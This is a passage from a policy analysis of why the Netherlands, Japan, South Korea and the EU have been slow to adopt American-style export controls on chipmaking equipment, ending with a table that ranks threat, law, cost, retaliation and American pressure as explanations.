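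China then blocked exports of Nexperia chips from Chinese plants and told the company's staff there to ignore orders from the Netherlands. By late October, Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories might close, and Honda shut plants in Mexico, according to CSIS. On 1 November, after Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year truce, China said it would ease the ban. European carmakers took until January 2026 to find a way around the shortage. The Dutch government later gave up control of the company.

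The Dutch government denied that it had acted because of American pressure. But according to court documents cited by Tan, Dutch officials told Nexperia that it might escape the American list if it removed Zhang. The damage fell on industries that had no part in the original dispute. After the Netherlands had already suffered for its role in the dispute over the ownership rule, Washington used the rule to bargain with Beijing and postponed it as part of their truce.

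### Did the threat come before the hesitation?

The dates suggest that retaliation was not the main reason for the first gaps. Dutch and Japanese officials were already hesitating in 2021 and 2022, and they settled the outline of their controls in January 2023. China's measures involving Micron, gallium and Nexperia all came later. The recorded disagreement at that stage was about which chips were dangerous, because the Dutch did not accept the American threshold.

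Governments can also fear future retaliation. Japan's rare-earth imports from China had been disrupted in 2010, and China had punished South Korean companies in 2017 over an American missile-defence system on South Korean soil. When Washington asked Seoul for equipment controls in 2024, officials worried that Beijing would penalise Samsung and SK Hynix. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had repeatedly warned Japan against further restrictions, and that Toyota feared for its supply of minerals. In these two cases, the fear existed at the time and was not an excuse added later.

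The evidence that Chinese retaliation influenced the Netherlands is weaker before 2025 and stronger since. Dutch officials experienced retaliation directly in the Nexperia dispute, and in April 2026 China combined several of its legal tools in new supply-chain security regulations. CSIS thinks a sweeping American law would almost certainly lead Beijing to use them sooner. Retaliation therefore helps explain why allies are reluctant to go further now, but it explains little about why the first Dutch control list was so short.

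### The threat that Washington held back

In 2022 the American threat worked quickly because allies could clearly avoid it by adopting matching controls. Washington did not offer the Netherlands and Japan that choice for most chipmaking equipment, and their exemptions of December 2024 came with no stated conditions. Suri concludes that the Biden administration pressed the allies hard and still fell short of full alignment. That is true of diplomatic pressure, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the legal threat would have worked.

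The Dutch have restricted exports when Washington has pressed them harder, as with extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2019 and older immersion machines in 2024. But a conditional threat can work slowly. South Korea received no exemption in December 2024 and did not propose a broader equipment list until July 2026.

Washington probably held back because its own industry needs ASML. American factories and TSMC cannot make advanced chips without the company's machines, so a serious break with the Netherlands would hurt the United States too. Repeated threats would also encourage ASML to replace its American parts, although Suri expects replacing them to be extremely difficult. Russia posed no comparable risk, because it bought little from the United States and American chipmakers could do without its supplies for a long time.

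### American sales and American credibility

Allies can also ask whether American companies would profit from the sales they give up. Lam still earned $2.89 billion from China in the quarter to September 2026, and China's share of its sales was higher than Tokyo Electron's earlier that year. If Japan stopped Tokyo Electron from selling China an etching machine that Lam could still supply, Lam might win the order.

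There is little evidence that American toolmakers have taken over sales given up by allied firms on a large scale. American rules on named buyers are stricter than Japan's, so Lam usually cannot make the sales that Tokyo Electron is under pressure to give up. TrendForce attributes recent Japanese losses mainly to Chinese toolmakers, which are also taking business from American firms. The suspicion is more reasonable for ordinary chip factories, which American companies can still supply. Equal rules for the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would remove most of it.

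American chip sales to China are harder to defend to allies. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a processor that Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier American limits. It agreed to license them in July, and in January 2026 it opened the way for sales of the much more powerful H200. TSMC makes the H200 with ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which the Netherlands will not let China buy. Tan argues that allies who gave up sales to China will now see burden-sharing as "a one-way street".

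The comparison is inexact because a Chinese company can use an H200 to train AI models but not to make more chips. An American official could therefore consistently allow H200 sales while banning sales of chipmaking machines. But the Dutch and Japanese governments heard for years that the danger was China's access to advanced computing. If Washington now accepts some of that access in return for revenue or better relations with Beijing, the allies have less reason to think their own exports are too dangerous to allow.

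These decisions came too late to have caused the delays of 2022 to 2024, but they may make the next request harder. The allies are also hearing two messages from Washington, since most of the demand for stricter rules in 2026 has come from Congress while the administration has sought better relations with China. BIS also has fewer people to persuade the allies. According to CSIS, it has cut back staff contacts with foreign governments and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements.

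ChinaTalk expects less damage to alliances. It notes that allies did not break with the United States over threats to annex Greenland, and it expects a dispute over export rules to matter less. That is probably right about the alliances, but a loyal ally can still refuse to give up profitable trade when American policy may change next year.

### Ranking the five explanations

The table tests each explanation against eight decisions. "Yes" means that we would have expected roughly what the government did from that explanation alone. For American pressure, "yes" also covers cases where Washington made no credible threat and the ally did little.

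| Decision | Threat | Law | Cost | Retaliation | American pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU on Crimea, 2014: late, military users only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU on Russia, 2022: broad ban in two days | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| South Korea on Russia, 2022: agreement in eight days | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands, 2019: no extreme-ultraviolet machines for China | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
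| Netherlands, 2023: short equipment list | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Japan, 2023: longer list, lenient licensing | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| South Korea on China, to 2026: slow, partial list | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Taiwan, 2025: Huawei and SMIC listed after trade had shrunk | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| **Yes / partly** | **4 / 1** | **3 / 2** | **6 / 1** | **3 / 2** | **6 / 2** |

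American pressure explains the eight cases best, though narrowly, followed by cost and then threat. Law and retaliation tie for last. Several of these judgements are debatable. Turkey, a ninth case, would count against American pressure, because it could have had the same exemption as South Korea in 2022 and did not take it. Pressure also ranks high partly because it is easy to attribute a government's inaction to a lack of pressure.

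The count understates the importance of the threat. The EU's decision in 2022 brought in 27 of the 38 partners, although either cost or the risk of retaliation would have led us to expect it to stay out. Russia was also the EU's main gas supplier in 2014, so neither factor explains why the EU responded so much more weakly to the annexation of Crimea.

American pressure also differed between the two cases, so even that comparison cannot separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the pressure. The effect of pressure is clearest in South Korea, which banned strategic exports before Washington offered an exemption and agreed to control other goods only afterwards. But Russia was a small market for those goods, so the case cannot show whether the same pressure would have worked if the controls had cost South Korea more. Cost and retaliation are just as hard to separate in China, because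 the companies with the most sales to lose there are also the most exposed to retaliation by Beijing.
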